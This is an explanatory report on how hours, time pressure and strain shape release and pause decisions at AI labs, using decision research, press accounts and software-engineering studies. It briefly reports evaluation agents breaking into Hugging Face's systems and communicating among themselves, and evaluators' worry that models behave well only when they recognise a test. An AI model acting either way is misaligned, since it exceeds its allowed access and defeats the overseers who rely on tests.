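# How working conditions affect high-stakes technical decisions in AI labs

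## What counts as a high-stakes technical judgement, and what makes it good

On 27 June 2026, a security monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

People at AI labs, the companies that train and release the most capable AI models, make high-stakes technical judgements throughout a model's development. They judge whether an anomaly, such as a test score that looks too good, comes from a software bug or from the model itself, and whether to halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, while colleagues find out. Before a release, they judge whether the evaluations were rigorous enough to rule out a danger, which safeguards the model needs, and finally whether to release it. They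 also decide on safeguards inside the lab. OpenAI, for example, describes weighing security against usefulness when it set how much of the internet its models could reach during training and testing.

A decision at an AI lab is a high-stakes technical judgement when it both rests on uncertain technical evidence and could cause serious harm if it is wrong. When a written rule settles the decision (no release if the model fails a given test), whoever wrote the rule made the judgement.

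Hours, deadlines, staffing, incentives, reporting lines and norms can make these judgements better or worse. Researchers have studied how this happens in medicine, aviation and spaceflight. There is little direct evidence from AI labs, and most of it comes from journalists or from the labs and their own staff.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision quality is how well people used the information, time and options they had when they made a decision. A lab that releases a model after one afternoon of testing may avoid harm by luck, and a lab that tests for months may release a model with a flaw that no existing test could have found. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". Whether it was a good bet depends on the stakes and the odds rather than on how it turned out.

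Outcomes still provide some evidence about how good a decision was. If an outsider does not know what the decision maker knew, a disaster suggests that the decision maker overlooked or ignored something. Once the outsider knows everything the decision maker knew, the disaster no longer suggests this. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the decision better or worse because of its outcome even then. Outcomes over a series of similar decisions also show how likely the danger was.

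To isolate the effect of outcomes on how people judge decisions, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions that included the odds. In one, a physician decides on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. They later asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings had also shown the bias towards decisions that turned out well.

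A student might suspect that a real doctor knows more than the story tells, so a further experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can know more than the stated odds. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. Ratings also depended on the outcome of the rejected option. Participants rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

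Because the original sample of twenty students was small, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. They fixed their main analyses in advance and showed each person only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure, a wider gap than in the 1988 study. Most of them, unlike the 1988 students, thought that outcomes should count, but the bias also appeared among the 44 who thought outcomes should not count.

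Professionals also judge decisions by their outcomes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, in failure or in a near-miss, where chance helped to avert the failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success. If a lab skips a test and no harm follows, it may likewise have been lucky, and its staff may never find out.

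Hindsight bias is a separate error, in which people judge an event to have been more likely once they know that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (2003, first published in 1975) gave readers a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Readers who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%. Those who had been told that the British won put it at 57.2%, although they were asked to judge from the same passage. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, which covered several events, readers gave an ending a higher probability when they had been told that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

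Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who believed the British had won rated that fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. This part of the finding bears most on warning signs. Fischhoff cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote that a signal "is always crystal clear" after the event.

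Later attempts to repeat his work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated a companion experiment in which people try to answer as if they did not know the ending. With 890 participants, they found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. The atlas lists Pinto (2024) as a second failure, but its abstract shares a sentence almost word for word with Seda's, so both may rest on the same sample. The size of the effect in this task is therefore uncertain. The bias has wider support. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports it from many experimental and real-world settings. According to the same review,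 warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they believed beforehand might reduce it.

In the case of the June alert, for example, whether the advice was poor depends on what the responders could see, or could have found out, on 27 June. In July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Knowing this makes it hard to see the alert as anything but a warning. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

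### Misses, false alarms and when to pause

Someone responding to a warning sign can err by carrying on when the danger is real (a miss) or by stopping when there is none (a false alarm). With the same evidence, a more cautious rule for when to stop reduces misses but adds false alarms, so reducing both requires better evidence.

How much caution is right depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability of serious trouble, given everything known so far. Call the cost of a needless pause C_pause and the cost of a missed danger C_miss, and suppose for now that a pause always catches the danger in time. Pausing is a mistake only if there is no trouble, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_pause. Carrying on is a mistake only if there is trouble, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Pausing is the better choice when

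*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_pause,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_pause / (C_pause + C_miss).

Suppose a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a needless pause, so that C_miss = 50 and C_pause = 1. The threshold for pausing is then 1/51, or about 2%. Now suppose a launch date is close, and the pressure makes a pause feel ten times as bad to the engineer who would have to call it. With C_pause = 10, the threshold becomes 10/60, or about 17%. An engineer who looks at the same evidence in both situations, and each time puts the chance of serious trouble at 5%, would stop the run in the first and let it continue in the second.

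The figures in this example are invented, but the threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm from a miss and the harm from a pause. Discounting the harm from a miss tenfold, perhaps because it would fall on strangers, raises the threshold to 17%, as does inflating the harm from a pause tenfold. A higher threshold is sometimes right. If a pause really would do ten times the damage, for instance because a hospital depends on the system, the threshold should be 17%. The higher threshold becomes a problem when the extra harm from a pause falls only on the person deciding, as with an angry manager or a lost bonus, while the harm from a miss falls on everyone else. The assumption that a pause always works also affects the threshold less than one might expect. If a pause catches the danger only half the time, C_miss gets half the weight, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 4%.

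If an engineer follows the rule and stops work at a 2% chance of disaster, no disaster would have happened in 49 cases out of 50. Colleagues who judge by results will see those stops as false alarms, and the engineer will feel more reluctant to pause again. Outcome bias can therefore raise the threshold for stopping work even if nobody's view of the danger has changed.

By the same reasoning, an evaluation is worth running only if its result could change a decision. Baron and Hershey used the case of a woman with a 5% chance of cancer, who agrees with her doctor to start treatment only if the chance reaches 20%. (The rule above gives 20% when a missed cancer is four times as bad as needless treatment.) An X-ray finds 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Of 1,000 such women, 50 have cancer and 40 of them test positive, as do 190 of the 950 who are healthy. A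 positive result therefore means a 40 in 230 chance of cancer, about 17%, which is still below the threshold. The doctor would not start treatment whatever the result, so the X-ray would add only cost and risk.

People still rate doctors higher for ordering the useless X-ray than for rightly skipping it. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave a doctor who ordered it 11.2, even when the woman turned out to have cancer. They gave a doctor who skipped it −1.0, even when she turned out not to have cancer. An AI lab can make the same mistake by giving credit for an evaluation that looks diligent but could never have stopped the release.

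### Where working conditions enter

Working conditions can affect a judgement at four points: what evidence people gather, how they think about it, what they tell others, and who is allowed to act on the judgement.

A team with two days for a week's worth of tests has less evidence to judge. Incentives can also reduce the evidence. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the psychologist Cristina Banks pointed out that rewarding people for being accident-free can lead them not to report accidents. Even with complete evidence, people can reason badly. A tired or anxious engineer may settle too soon on the harmless explanation, or may have come to see a pause as far more damaging than it is.

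Someone may also reach a sound conclusion and not share it. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School told the same workshop that people keep safety concerns to themselves because of oppressive hierarchies, or because they fear looking incompetent or negative. Information can fail to get through even when no one is afraid to speak up. OpenAI records that in early July the significance of the agents' communication with one another "was not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response. And the people who see the danger may lack the power to act. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, described a case in which humans could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash.

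A real danger leads to the right action only if all four points hold. If each holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, that happens only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). It also matters which one fails, since better sleep won't help an engineer who has no authority to stop the run. Safety culture, the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety, probably affects all four.

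### What each kind of evidence can establish

The best evidence on whether a working condition causes worse decisions would be a field trial in which a lab randomly assigns some of its teams to a new schedule or review procedure, leaves the others as they were, and compares their decisions. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed to begin with. Such trials are hard to arrange, and it would be unethical to exhaust a team deliberately before a dangerous release.

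In a laboratory experiment, Fischhoff could attribute the jump from 33.8% to 57.2% to knowledge of the ending because participants were randomly assigned the version they read. Such experiments don't show whether an effect found in students answering a questionnaire is the same size, or exists at all, among specialists who have months of context, colleagues to consult and something to lose.

Surveys and workplace records cover real jobs but show only that two things occur together. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. The study found that people recognised near-misses more often when leaders stressed safety over other goals such as efficiency. The leaders' emphasis may have made people more attentive, or leaders may have talked more about safety on missions that people were already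 worried about. Repeated measurements can show which change came first, but a third factor may still have caused both.

An accident inquiry reconstructs in detail who knew what, whom they told and who had the power to stop. It can make a strong case that a deadline or someone's failure to speak up contributed to that accident. It cannot show how often the same deadline does no harm, because nobody holds an inquiry into a launch that went well. Its investigators also know the outcome, and Fischhoff's results suggest that this knowledge makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was.

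Testimony is the weakest evidence about causes, because people who speak out are rarely typical of those who stay silent, and they have their own views of why things went wrong. But it is among the strongest evidence about what happens inside AI labs, because current and former staff have direct knowledge, while the experiments took place elsewhere. A lab's report on its own incident is also testimony. OpenAI could draw on internal records that few outsiders have seen, but it also chose which of them to publish.

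## Hours, pace and strain reported inside AI labs

In October 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. The BBC followed in August 2026 with accounts from current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and in September 2026 the Financial Times reported on stress among people who build and test AI models. Most of the public evidence on working conditions inside AI labs comes from these three reports, which are based on interviews.

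### Long weeks and sprints

A 100-hour week means more than 14 hours a day with no day off, which leaves someone who sleeps eight hours a night 12 hours a week for everything else. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (2025), a Journal article reprinted in Mint, opens by attributing these hours to a small group of sought-after researchers and executives, several of whom compared their situation to war. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said they were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years".

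*100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, a PYMNTS summary of the same article, overstates the Journal's figure in its headline, since the figure covers top researchers and executives and most members of an AI team are neither. The summary quotes Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind, who said that everyone was working all the time and "there doesn't seem to be any kind of natural stopping point". Many of the people the Journal interviewed said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends.

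The BBC's most detailed account of hours comes from one former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025. This person worked at least 70 hours in most weeks there, according to *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), TechSpot's summary of the BBC report. They now work 50 to 60 hours a week at an AI start-up, except during sprints, the intense periods before a launch. They also described regular "crisis meetings" at OpenAI and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs.

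Other employees told the BBC about sprints at OpenAI and Anthropic that lasted for weeks. TechSpot reports that these could involve more than 90 hours of work a week. A second summary, Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*, says that some employees worked more than 90 hours in seven days. That could mean a single extreme week within a longer sprint, which would affect people very differently from a month of such weeks. Neither company responded to the BBC's requests for comment. Asia Business Daily notes that US federal law sets no limit on weekly hours for anyone aged 16 or over.

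At Meta, workers also complained that they had no say in being moved to AI teams. A current and a former employee said that colleagues spoke of being "drafted" when managers transferred them with little warning. "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit," the former employee said. Workers described late nights, weekends and feeling on call even when they were not working. Meta has reportedly softened its approach, though only after moving many people, and a spokesperson declined to comment. An engineer transferred this way may not know the project well enough to recognise an odd result, and may be slow to object to a decision if refusing the transfer would have cost them their job.

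Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, spoke to the BBC under his own name. He said that Google had shifted processors and memory to AI projects, that engineering systems elsewhere in the company failed more often, and that engineers worked through the night to deal with the problems. He also said his sleep and health have improved since he left. Google declined to comment. If his account is accurate, a lab's push on AI can also exhaust employees who don't work on models.

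Two other pieces of evidence don't depend on interviews with staff, but neither measures hours at a lab. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 the Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees working on the company's Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. This shows what one powerful person wanted. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) cites card-spending data from the finance company Ramp, which recorded a jump in weekend takeaway orders in San Francisco that year. The data suggest that more people were working on Saturdays, but they aren't limited to AI labs.

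### Stress at a testing institute and at the labs

The Financial Times reported on 22 September 2026 that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had taken sick leave because of stress and were receiving counselling. AISI is a public body that tests the most capable AI models, often before their release. According to a summary of the report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, sources said that staff had low morale and burnout, which they blamed on tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worry about how fast AI was spreading and improving. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary, attributes the point about testing schedules to four people.

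UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. If "several" means five, and all five were technical staff, just under 5% of them took stress leave. Whether that is high depends on how common such leave is in comparable jobs, and its effect on testing depends on who was away. A team with two specialists in biological risks, for example, would lose half of them if one took leave. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* argues that losing experienced testers reduces the capacity for independent checks, a point it does not attribute to the Financial Times.

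Kommersant also cites a former AISI employee, who explained the strain by saying that believing you are working on the most important problem in the world can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. Longer testing schedules would do little to relieve strain that comes from this belief.

SBS reports similar complaints from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the detail comes from one DeepMind employee, who said making AI safer felt like an impossible task. The employee said many people were leaving or taking leave for their mental health, partly because they felt they were losing control and partly because they felt they were building something harmful. The employee pointed to a dispute at Google in April over the use of its AI for classified military work. These accounts seem closer to moral distress than to exhaustion. Moral distress is the strain of believing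 that one's work is wrong or dangerous while feeling unable to change it. A shorter week might help an exhausted engineer but not one who thinks the project should not exist. "Many" is the employee's impression, and nobody has published a count of mental-health leave at DeepMind.

### People who named health or strain

Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that she was stepping down because of prolonged stress and health problems. According to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report, she told colleagues in a note that she no longer felt able to keep up the pace that a start-up demands. She said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than in any other period of her life, but did not name an illness.

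Hieu Pham was still at OpenAI in February 2026 when he wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing", a post quoted in Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). He later left and returned to Vietnam. According to SBS, he said on leaving that building something extremely intelligent comes at a price, and described the decline in mental health as real, miserable, frightening and dangerous. Weng blamed the pace of work. Pham's two statements suggest that fear of the technology played a part in his case, though they don't show how much, or what part his hours played. (The Financial Times also counted more than 12 senior researchers who left the three labs over two years after voicing concerns about safety, which is a separate reason for going.)

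IT之家 groups Weng with two executives whose cases are weaker evidence. Fidji Simo of OpenAI, who has a chronic condition that causes palpitations, dizziness and fainting, took medical leave and then became a part-time adviser. Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI who was diagnosed with Lyme disease, an infection, moved to an informal advisory role. Both may have been too ill to do their jobs, which doesn't mean the work caused their illnesses.

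None of these departures shows whether strain had affected anyone's technical decisions. In Interconnects' *Burning out*, Nathan Lambert, who helps train the openly released Olmo models, argues that overwork pushes people towards narrower and less creative approaches. He writes that as his burnout deepens, his writing gets worse and "My ability to spot technical dead ends goes with it." This is one person's account of himself, and it concerns making models better rather than whether they are safe. But noticing that an approach won't work seems to take much the same skill as noticing that a test result can't be right.

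### How AI tools can add work

People who build AI tools also use them, and research at other technology companies suggests that these tools can lengthen their users' working week.

*In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an eight-month study of an unnamed US technology company of about 200 people. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, held 40 in-depth interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. They found that AI tools made it easy to start a task, so employees started more, including kinds of work they had not done before. Employees began to prompt the tools during what had been natural breaks, until work filled most of the day. They felt pressure to keep up as they saw colleagues producing more, although the company had not required anyone to use AI. They also ran several tasks at once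 and switched between them more often.

Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* adds that employees prompted AI over lunch and in meetings, and that some found their free moments less refreshing. Engineers also had to help co-workers who had produced unfinished software with AI. The researchers warned that the early gains could give way to fatigue, poorer work and more resignations. They recommended deliberate pauses to reconsider assumptions, and protected time for uninterrupted work.

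The findings about pressure and fatigue come from the 40 interviews, although some accounts of the study mention hundreds of employees. The team described the research in the *Harvard Business Review* while it was still in progress. A study of a single company cannot separate the effect of AI tools from other changes there during those eight months, and interviews do not measure whether decisions got worse.

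Larger datasets are also suggestive but no more conclusive. Multitudes, a New Zealand company that helps businesses track software work, followed more than 500 developers. Scientific American reports that they merged 27.2% more pull requests (approved packages of code) and made 19.6% more code submissions outside their normal hours. Multitudes' founder, Lauren Peate, said interviews suggested that people felt pressed to get more done and put in more hours. The counts alone don't establish that anyone worked later, because evening submissions would also rise if developers submitted more code at every hour of the day.

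Some of the added work is checking. Neil Thompson of MIT told the BBC that the time workers save goes to adopting the new tools, verifying their output and looking for errors. Checking may also get harder. In an Anthropic experiment described by Scientific American, software engineers solved a task using an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help were slightly faster, though not by a statistically significant margin, and scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Lab staff need to understand their code to decide whether a strange result comes from a bug or from the model. The experiment did not test such decisions, or engineers working with code they had known for years.

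### The case for intense work

Many of the researchers in the Journal's report said they kept long hours by choice. Sewak told the paper that she had good ideas, was competing against time and did not want to leave ideas unexplored. Batson called his field "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now". Lambert, who rowed for Cornell University, compares the work to training for a championship team, where 20 hours a week on top of full-time study can feel easy to someone who loves it. A retired software engineer told Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter on the software industry, that her generation had worked the same way in the 1970s because computers were new and exciting.

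Another argument for having a few people work very hard is practical. Lambert writes that around the launch of ChatGPT, the later stages of training a model might have had two or three separate steps. Teams now merge and reorder many intermediate versions, and each person has to keep far more in mind. That knowledge is hard to hand over at the end of a shift, and an engineer who has all of it may notice a problem that a well-rested newcomer would miss. When Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit in October 2025, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision and that "each person will be more load-bearing". Fewer conversations make decisions faster but leave fewer chances for somebody to point out a mistake, and a team that relies so heavily on each member copes badly when one of them is ill.

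Many people in the industry also believe that the next few years will settle which companies survive. Orosz (2025) describes the reasoning in *The Pulse #142* but does not accept it. The first company to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, could use it to build still better AI, and its rivals would never catch up. On that view, a few exhausting years are worth it. But if the period really is decisive, a missed danger does more harm, as does a delay. Under the rule for pausing, the belief therefore doesn't by itself justify taking more risks.

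Some employers say openly what they expect. Scott Wu, who runs the AI coding start-up Cognition, wrote that the company tells applicants about its "extreme performance culture" so that they aren't surprised later. He also conceded that staff of Windsurf, which Cognition had taken over, had not expected to join Cognition. Orosz points to pay as another factor, saying that many people would accept 80-hour weeks for one to three years if they could leave with $10 million.

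How freely people choose to work long hours varies a good deal. Lambert thinks the best researchers keep going partly because they feel they will otherwise fall behind. The Meta employees who felt drafted did not describe having a choice, and harsh performance reviews make it risky to go home early. Orosz expects long hours to bring more sick leave, lower productivity and more departures. Long hours also shut out good candidates who have families or live far from the office. A completely free choice would answer the complaint that employers are treating people unfairly, but an engineer who chose to work until two in the morning would still be tired when the test results arrived.

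### How typical the accounts are

No representative survey of hours or strain among AI lab staff appears to exist. The closest is a survey that Spencer Greenberg described to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. His team surveyed people working on what they saw as neglected global problems, including threats to humanity's survival, factory farming and building the effective altruism movement. Of 80 respondents, 59% reported burnout and 68% had difficulty switching off from work. Just over half said that psychological problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. People who were struggling may have been more likely to respond, and the figures do not separate AI lab staff from other respondents.

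The press reports have the same weakness. Journalists have little reason to write about a researcher who works 45 hours a week and likes the job, and people who have left may remember the worst months best. Some people who boast about their hours are also exaggerating. Lambert calls plenty of the talk "performative flexing" but insists that enough of it is real. The reports could also err in the other direction, because people on stress leave may not want to talk to a newspaper and people who fear a bad review may not dare to. It is therefore hard to say even whether the published figures are too high or too low.

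These reports also come from fewer sources than it may seem. Many articles about 100-hour weeks repeat the Journal's single report. The BBC's accounts of 90-hour sprints concern OpenAI and Anthropic, while its accounts of forced transfers concern Meta. Combining these accounts would describe a lab that may not exist, with one company's longest hours and another's harshest management.

Hours in peak weeks are also a poor guide to hours over the whole year. Suppose an engineer works 55 hours in an ordinary week and 90 hours a week during two four-week sprints. The average for the year is about 60 hours a week, which Brin called the sweet spot. That average may be the better guide to someone's health over several years, but the sprint matters more for the decision to release a model, because sprints come just before launches, when staff have to decide whether the last test results are good enough.

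## Time pressure: less evidence and earlier conclusions

Time pressure means having less time for a task or decision than people need to take their usual care. Just before a launch, it can leave a team with too few test results. It can also lead people to reach a conclusion before reading all the results available. A lab can make up for a shortage of results by running more tests at once, but the extra results don't help if an engineer stops reading after the first reassuring chart.

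### How many runs it takes to see a rare fault

An AI model can respond differently each time it gets the same input. One test run is therefore not enough to verify a system, according to *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* by Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for laws on independent checks of AI companies.

Suppose a model deletes files it should have left alone in 1 run out of 1,000. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all avoid this fault is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% for 1,000 runs and 5% for 3,000. A team that runs the test 1,000 times will therefore miss the fault more than a third of the time. If customers then use the model for a million such jobs a day, it would wrongly delete files about 1,000 times a day.

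If each run takes six hours and the lab can do 100 at once, it can complete 400 a day. All 3,000 runs would take seven and a half days, so a team with two and a half days could complete only 1,000.

Whether 1,000 runs are enough depends partly on what the team believed beforehand. Suppose it thought there was a 20% chance that the model has this fault. After 1,000 clean runs, the chance is (0.2 × 0.37) / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8), or about 8%. After 3,000 it is about 1%. If the team should pause at anything above 2%, the threshold in the earlier example, it should go ahead after 3,000 clean runs but not after 1,000, though in either case it could truthfully report that it had found no problem.

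Correlated runs make a miss more likely. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 300 different tasks, each repeated ten times, and one task in 1,000 triggers the fault every time while the rest never do. The average rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the repeats add no information. The chance of missing the fault is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, instead of the 5% for independent runs. A team in a hurry may well end up with this kind of test, since repeating a task takes one command and writing a good new one can take a day.

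The worst case is a model that can tell when it is being tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators said they worry about models changing their behaviour to pass. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, repeating a test it recognises won't reveal how it behaves otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, warns more generally that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

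### Why people settle sooner

Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to describe how people trade accuracy for speed. In this model, a person choosing between two answers adds up evidence that arrives a little at a time. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards the right answer at an average rate *v*, while random noise of size *s* pushes it back and forth. The person chooses the right answer if the total reaches +*a* first, and the wrong one if it reaches −*a* first. The distance *a* is how much evidence the person wants before deciding. The model gives

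error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*av*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.

When *v*, *s* and *a* are all 1, a decision takes 0.76 arbitrary time units on average and is wrong 12% of the time. Halving *a* to 0.5 cuts the average time to 0.23 units and raises the error rate to 27%, because the person acts on less evidence, even though its quality is unchanged. Doubling *a* to 2 instead raises the average time to 1.93 units and lowers the error rate to about 2%.

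Moving both boundaries closer increases both misses and false alarms. A deadline might also bias the decision towards one answer. Suppose an engineer keeps the boundaries at 1 but, because everyone expects the launch to go ahead, starts halfway to the "harmless" boundary. If the danger is real, the engineer misses it 36% of the time instead of 12%. If there is no danger, false alarms fall from 12% to 3%. The engineer would also decide faster when the evidence favours "harmless", and on a launch day people could mistake that speed for efficiency.

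Researchers built the model for fast, simple choices, such as whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. A release decision takes days, involves many people and lets them order more tests, so the model is only an illustration here and its percentages don't apply to AI labs. The model also assumes that people always choose, but people under pressure sometimes try to put a decision off.

### What software engineers do under pressure

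There is more evidence from software engineering, which resembles much of the work in an AI lab. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and concluded that small to moderate time pressure improves efficiency. Among the papers that measured outcomes in companies or experiments, seven found that people worked more efficiently under time pressure, for instance finding more defects per hour. Two found that it helped up to a point and then did harm, and two found that it made people less efficient.

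Nine papers found lower quality under time pressure and three found the opposite. Two of those three rest on tiny differences that could easily be chance, and the third reports a simple correlation that doesn't account for other differences between projects. Two of the nine are also weak, because a difference at least as large as the one reported would turn up more than 30% of the time even if pressure had no effect. The papers mostly agree that quality falls, but they don't establish by how much. The reviewers suspect that it falls simply because people spend less time on the work.

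An experiment on manual software testing shows how both findings can be true. Students with a time limit each found fewer defects than students without one, but found more per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers pooling their results would find about as many defects as one tester without a time limit, with 59% less total effort, or 71% more defects with the same effort, though someone would have to sort out the duplicates. For an AI lab, this suggests that several people taking short, separate looks at a model could find more than one person taking a long look. It doesn't support shortening everyone's time without adding testers.

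The evidence that people settle too soon is more mixed. In an eye-tracking experiment on choosing software to buy, people under time pressure looked at each item more briefly and focused on general headings over details. But they were less confident in their choices and more inclined to postpone them. They searched for information best when they had a time limit and also had to write down their reasons. A lab could easily try asking for a few written reasons before a release decision, though the experiment didn't test decisions about safety.

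Another experiment found that people under high time pressure were less willing to continue a troubled software project. This may not reassure anyone who worries that deadlines keep people from stopping, because abandoning a project that is going badly is different from delaying one that is nearly finished and seems to be going well, as is usually the case before a model's release.

The clearest example of deciding too fast comes from a 19-month study of an internet start-up that started with four students, reached a value of $125 million and then went bankrupt. Its managers deliberately created a sense of emergency. Quick decisions helped the company grow at first, but the managers later ignored valid objections because deciding fast had become more important than deciding well. A study of one failed company can't show how often this happens, and knowing the outcome may have influenced the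 researchers' account.

How people feel about the pressure may also matter. In a survey of software teams, decisions were better when people found the pressure stimulating, but no worse when they found it annoying. People who enjoy the pressure may be those whose project is going well, so the survey doesn't show that enjoying it improves decisions.

Most studies also end too early to measure all the harm that time pressure does. Hurried engineers often look efficient over a single project. Yet most of the models that companies use to estimate software costs assume that a compressed schedule increases the total work, partly because mistakes have to be fixed later. Kuutila and colleagues think both could be right, with the gains appearing early and the losses later. An AI lab might launch sooner but notice the losses only after release.

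### Which tasks suffer most

Testing is especially likely to lose time because it usually comes last. If designers and programmers each finish a week late and the release date doesn't move, the testers lose two weeks. People under time pressure also check one another's work less. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, making it the most common one. A study of 31 developers in four companies found that near a release they avoided programming in pairs and worked alone to get more done.

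Tasks that require working out a correct method seem to suffer more than routine ones. At one telecoms company, time pressure was recorded as the root cause of 40% of all defects, including 70% of algorithm defects but only 17% of missing or wrong features. These figures rely on someone judging afterwards what caused each defect, so they may overstate the effect of deadlines, which are a convenient explanation.

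An experiment on writing database queries supports the same conclusion. People with less time wrote fewer correct queries and did not work noticeably faster. The experimenters thought the participants had no good way to speed up. A person can skim a document or skip a few test cases, but can't easily do half the reasoning behind a query and still get the right answer.

In AI labs, running a prepared set of tests is probably easier to speed up, since it mostly needs more computers. Working out whether a strange result comes from a bug or from the model itself seems more like designing an algorithm. No study in the review tested this in an AI lab, and a defect in a database query is far simpler than a warning sign from a model.

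Experience may protect people from the effects of time pressure, but the evidence conflicts. In one accounting study, professionals did better under time pressure while students did worse. But in an experiment on software maintenance, people with little knowledge improved by 16% under pressure and those with more knowledge by 6%. Experts may pick out what matters quickly, which would explain the first result, or they may already have been working near their limit, which would explain the second.

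Some companies have tried adding slack instead of relaxing every deadline. One large software company added buffer periods after several weeks of ordinary work. During these periods, programmers stopped coding, had no set tasks, and used the time to deal with surprises and think about what had changed. Teams with buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. A lab could schedule a similar gap between the last test and the release decision, as long as managers didn't fill it with late engineering work.

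### How OpenAI shortened its tests

In 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o, which it released that May, into about a week.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had only days to test OpenAI's newer o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. People involved said that the tests were less thorough and short of resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with its competitors. One current tester called the approach "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Reducing tests to keep up with competitors would be an example of production pressure, in which an organisation's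 push for output and speed competes with caution.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. OpenAI's announcement of the update described a growing set of automated evaluations that could keep pace with more frequent releases, and expert "deep dives" to check that those evaluations measured the right things.

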